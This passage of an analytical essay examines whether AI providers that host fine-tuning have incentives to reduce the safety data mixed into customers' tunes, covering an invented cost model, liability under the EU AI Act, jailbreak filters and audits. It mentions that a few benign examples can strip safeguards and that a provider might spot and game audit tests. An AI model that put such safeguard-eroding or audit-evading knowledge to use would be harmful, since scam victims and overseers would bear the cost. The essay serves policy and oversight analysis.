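| Customers notice | Plausible | Users complain about refusals, but small losses of accuracy are hard to see |
| Less safety data means more harmful answers | Measured, with exceptions | Poor examples can make a model less safe |
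| Most of the harm falls on other people, later | Plausible | Depends on how people use the model |
| Dissatisfied customers leave | Untested | Alternatives exist, but switching takes work |
| The provider gains by lowering the safety share | Untested | Follows only if the other premises hold |

Lower accuracy is unlikely to drive customers away because the loss is hard to detect. The average loss at a mixing ratio of 1% was 0.15 percentage points, while the margin of error is about 3.5 points for a model that gets 80% of 500 test questions right. Refusals are easier to notice. A change of style could also matter, because style is part of what customers pay for. The software vendor Tessl quotes a 2025 OpenAI report that promoted fine-tuned models as better at understanding an industry's "terminology, style, and context".

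The harm often reaches people who have no dealings with the provider. If a tuned model helps someone write a convincing scam, the victim loses money and may never learn which model wrote the message. Customers can suffer too. Stanford HAI imagines a company that tunes a model for a school app without realizing that the tuning also removes safety measures. Pupils could be harmed, and the company could be liable.

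Dissatisfied customers could move to another service or tune an open model themselves, but they would have to train and test again. Few would do that over an occasional refusal. Providers probably have the strongest incentive to weaken the protection when their customers are security companies and others whose ordinary work resembles harmful use.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that a provider uses the same safety share, s, for all its customers and chooses it to minimize

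B(s) + K(s) + p × L(s).

B(s) is the profit the provider loses because customers dislike the results, and K(s) is the cost of the extra training. L(s) is the total harm expected from the tuned models, and p is the fraction of that harm the provider pays for through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation.

In this invented example, each percentage point of safety data costs the provider $90,000 a year in lost business and $10,000 in training. Without safety data, the models cause $5 million of harm a year. A share of 0.5% halves that, and each further addition helps less:

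L(s) = $5 million × 0.5 / (0.5 + s), with s in percentage points.

If the provider pays for 4% of the harm, its yearly costs are as follows:

| Safety share | Lost business and training | Total harm | Harm the provider pays for | Provider's total cost | Cost counting all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $5,000,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $2,500,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $2,550,000 |
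| 1.5% | $150,000 | $1,250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 4.5% | $450,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $470,000 | $950,000 |
| 9.5% | $950,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 | $960,000 | $1,200,000 |

The provider does best with a 0.5% share of safety data, but the best share counting all the harm is 4.5%. Choosing 0.5% instead of 4.5% saves the provider $320,000 a year and causes an extra $1.92 million of harm to other people.

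More generally, the provider should keep adding safety data until the next bit costs as much as it saves. That gives

s = √(p × H × c / (b + k)) − c,

where H is the harm without safety data, c is the share that halves it, and b and k are the lost business and training cost per percentage point. Setting p to 1 gives the share that counts all the harm. If p is 1% or less in this example, the provider's best choice is no safety data at all.

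The next table shows what happens if liability rises or over-refusal falls.

| Change | Provider's chosen share | Total harm | Provider's total cost | Best share counting all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | $2,500,000 | $150,000 | 4.5% |
| Liability rises: p goes from 4% to 16% | 1.5% | $1,250,000 | $350,000 | 4.5% |
| Over-refusal falls: b goes from $90,000 to $15,000 | 1.5% | $1,250,000 | $87,500 | 9.5% |

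Higher liability and lower over-refusal both halve the harm, but higher liability more than doubles the provider's costs, while lower over-refusal cuts them by about 40%. A provider would therefore resist higher liability and welcome lower over-refusal. Cheap ways to reduce over-refusal, such as rewording the refusals, help customers and also weaken the provider's incentive to cut protection.

The model assumes that more safety data always reduces harm, which was not true in several experiments, and it holds the quality of the examples fixed. A provider that found better examples could cut the share of safety data from 10% to 1% and protect people more, so a lower share doesn't prove that protection is weaker. The last column counts every lost sale as a loss to society, although a customer who moves to an equally good rival loses little. But it leaves out the losses of customers who stay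 and put up with the refusals.

### What business customers want

Many business customers want a safe model because they bear the cost when it misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The provider decides how much safety data to train on, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add more safety data before the firms compete for consumers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the travel agency bears the cost. The provider benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

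The provider may still invest too little, because it captures only part of the value it creates. Suppose that the firms pay a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the model, and that they would add some safety data of their own in any case. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then trains on about this fraction of the safety data that would maximize the whole industry's profit:

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

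Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its safety data carries over to the firms' tasks. If both are one half, the provider uses about a quarter of the best amount of safety data, and even less if it charges by the token.

Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, so this result doesn't account for over-refusal. Any business a provider lost to over-refusal would give it another reason to invest too little. The main analysis also leaves out the provider's own liability and reputation, and covers everyday accidents rather than catastrophes.

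Competition, however, generally leads the firms together to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because each gains an advantage over its rivals by reducing its own accidents. If the provider cuts its safety data, firms that already add their own increase it by just enough to keep the total protection unchanged. But the firms in Tsoy's model know how much the provider has done, and real customers can't make up for a reduction they don't know about.

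Rules that apply only to customers could lead the provider to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider and a customer who share a product's revenue. More safety brings more revenue, but each side's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. In a simple example with invented numbers, the two sides split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 4, and each side's cost equals the square of the units it adds. Each side then adds one unit, for a total of 2.

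Now suppose a law requires the customer's product to reach a safety level of 1.8. The provider can then leave all the safety work to the customer. Its profit rises from 3 to 3.6, the customer's falls from 3 to 0.36, and the product is less safe than without the law. In the paper, the two sides bargain over the split, and this effect appears across a wide range of conditions.

Tsoy's model does not produce this effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In both models, suitable rules that apply to the provider can increase safety. Laufer and colleagues favor standards for both sides. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for either side doesn't reduce investment in safety, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

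### Who answers for a tuned model?

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the duties attached to a general-purpose model mostly stay with its original provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Ordinary customers are far below that threshold. For example, a customer who fine-tunes for three epochs on 10,000 examples of 300 tokens each processes 9 million tokens. If the model was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is about one-millionth of the original amount, and the threshold is more than 300,000 times higher.

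The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. In a hosted service, the provider runs the training but the customer supplies the data, so lawyers could argue about which of them modified the model. For a fine-tune this small, the provider keeps the model duties either way. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, reaches the same conclusion for a company that modestly tunes a model and sells a product under its own brand. That company is responsible for the product, which the Act calls an AI system, but takes on no extra duties for the underlying model.

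Both companies may have duties after a large enough modification, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission offers fallback thresholds for companies that can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, a common problem with closed models.

The Act places its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has this risk. These providers must test their models, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules. But the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

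These duties give providers some reason to keep refusals intact, but the FAQ sets no minimum share of safety data and no limit on over-refusal. Weakening the protection could plausibly breach the duty to reduce systemic risks if it made it easier to build a weapon, but probably would not if it only led to a few more scam messages.

The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, so they don't address compensation for victims. In *Surgery*, a paper on a technical defense, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) place full responsibility for safety on the provider because it hosts the tuned model. They warn of legal liability but give no legal analysis. Stanford HAI's warning was about customers' liability. Courts could hold the provider, the customer or both responsible, and contracts may shift the cost between them, so p is uncertain.

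A company also can't pay out more in liability than its assets and insurance allow. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, p falls, so liability is a weak incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

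### Reputation and rivals

A provider can also have reason to keep its protections because of its reputation. It could lose far more business over a widely reported crime involving a tuned model than over a few unnecessary refusals. But strict limits can hurt its reputation with some customers.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government illustrates both effects. According to Nolan, the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic kept its limits and lost a major customer, but its prospectus warns that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The dispute was about permitted uses, not about adding safety data to fine-tunes, so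 it is only an analogy.

Providers may also hesitate to act alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow the development of advanced AI unless the whole industry does. A provider could take the same view of mixing in safety data, refusing to adopt a minimum standard alone but accepting one that also binds its rivals.

### Alternatives to a general reduction

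A provider that loses business to over-refusal can respond without weakening protection for every customer. It could, for example, offer vetted customers, such as established security companies, a smaller share of safety data. Vetting gives the provider information about who is asking, which safety examples cannot supply.

In the invented model, suppose that vetted customers' models would cause a quarter of the usual harm without safety data, but that each percentage point of safety data costs four times as much because so much of these customers' work sounds harmful. Counting all harm, the best share of safety data then falls from 4.5% to 0.75%, so a lower share would be reasonable for these customers even if the provider had to pay for all the harm. The provider would still have to check how they use the model, since a vetted company may offer it to unvetted users. Providers competing for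 customers could also make the vetting easier to pass.

**Screening and filters** let the provider use less safety data or none. Screening the customer's file isn't enough by itself. Stanford HAI reports that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples could break a model's safeguards, even when the examples were not explicitly harmful and moderation tools did not flag them. Filters on prompts and responses can catch some of what the model no longer refuses.

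Filters also have drawbacks. A blog post, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), summarizes Anthropic's results from using filters to block jailbreaks. The first version reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but used substantial computing power and refused some harmless requests. A later version added only about 1% to computing costs and rarely refused harmless requests. These results don't show how well the filters would work on models that customers have tuned.

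A 1% overhead on every request can still require more computation than mixing safety data into a fine-tune. If a service handles 100,000 requests a month at 500 tokens each, the overhead equals 500,000 tokens a month. For a customer with 10,000 training examples, a 1% safety share requires 101 safety examples, or about 15,000 tokens per epoch at 150 tokens each. Training takes more computation per token than answering requests, but the provider does it only once per fine-tune.

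The provider must also decide whether to absorb the cost of those extra training tokens or bill customers for them. The amount is trivial for most customers. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 15,000 tokens cost 15 cents. This gives the provider little reason to cut the safety share, unless the share is much higher or the provider has to write new examples for each customer. One advantage of billing customers is that an itemized bill would show how much safety data the provider had added.

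If providers disclosed the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data, customers could test for over-refusal and add more examples if they thought the provider had used too few. The Commission's FAQ already requires providers to tell companies that build on their models about the type and origin of training data and how they selected it. It doesn't specify whether that includes safety examples added to a customer's fine-tune.

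Disclosing the share of safety data has drawbacks, because customers might choose the provider with the lowest share and a malicious customer could estimate how much harmful data would overcome the protection. Customers would learn more from the rates of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, measured on standard tests for models tuned on several kinds of data, than from the share.

In 2024, Stanford HAI recommended telling customers that safeguards might not survive fine-tuning. It also recommended that policymakers encourage companies to share their safeguards rather than withhold them for competitive advantage. A shared collection of good safety examples would make protection cheaper for every provider, so providers would gain less by neglecting it.

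Finally, a provider can **end the service**, as OpenAI is doing, though it gives other reasons. The effect on safety depends on what customers do next. They keep the original model's refusals if they return to it with a better prompt, but they may train without any safety data if they tune an open model themselves.

### Detecting a hidden reduction

If a provider quietly reduced the share of safety data, customers would be unlikely to complain. Their models would refuse fewer harmless requests, which would look like an improvement, and accuracy would barely change. Customers see the finished model but not the safety examples, and they usually don't have an otherwise identical model trained with the old share to compare it with. Even if a customer noticed more harmful answers, the cause could be a new base model, a different random seed or the customer's own data.

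Outside auditors could still check whether protection had changed by opening ordinary customer accounts, submitting the same harmless datasets every few months and testing the tuned models on a fixed set of harmful requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 requests per model, or about 1,060 for a rise from 5% to 8%. They would also need several training runs each time, because results vary from run to run. Using several datasets would also be necessary, so that the provider could not recognize the test and treat it differently.

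Such an audit can't identify what caused the results it measures. A provider could keep the share at 1% and switch to worse examples, or cut the share and compensate with better ones. To learn what had changed, auditors would need access to the provider's training records, which could show the number of safety examples and tokens in each run, their weight in training, and whether the examples were still the same. The provider could publish a cryptographic hash of its safety dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, without revealing the examples. Auditors could then ask the provider to repeat a sample of fine-tunes with and without the safety data, and compare harmful answers, over-refusal and task accuracy.

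An audit deters a provider only if the expected penalty exceeds what the provider saves. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but real auditors would miss some violations. In the invented example, the drop from 4.5% to 0.5% saves the provider $320,000 a year. If auditors had a 10% chance of catching it each year, the fine would have to exceed $3.2 million to make the drop unprofitable.
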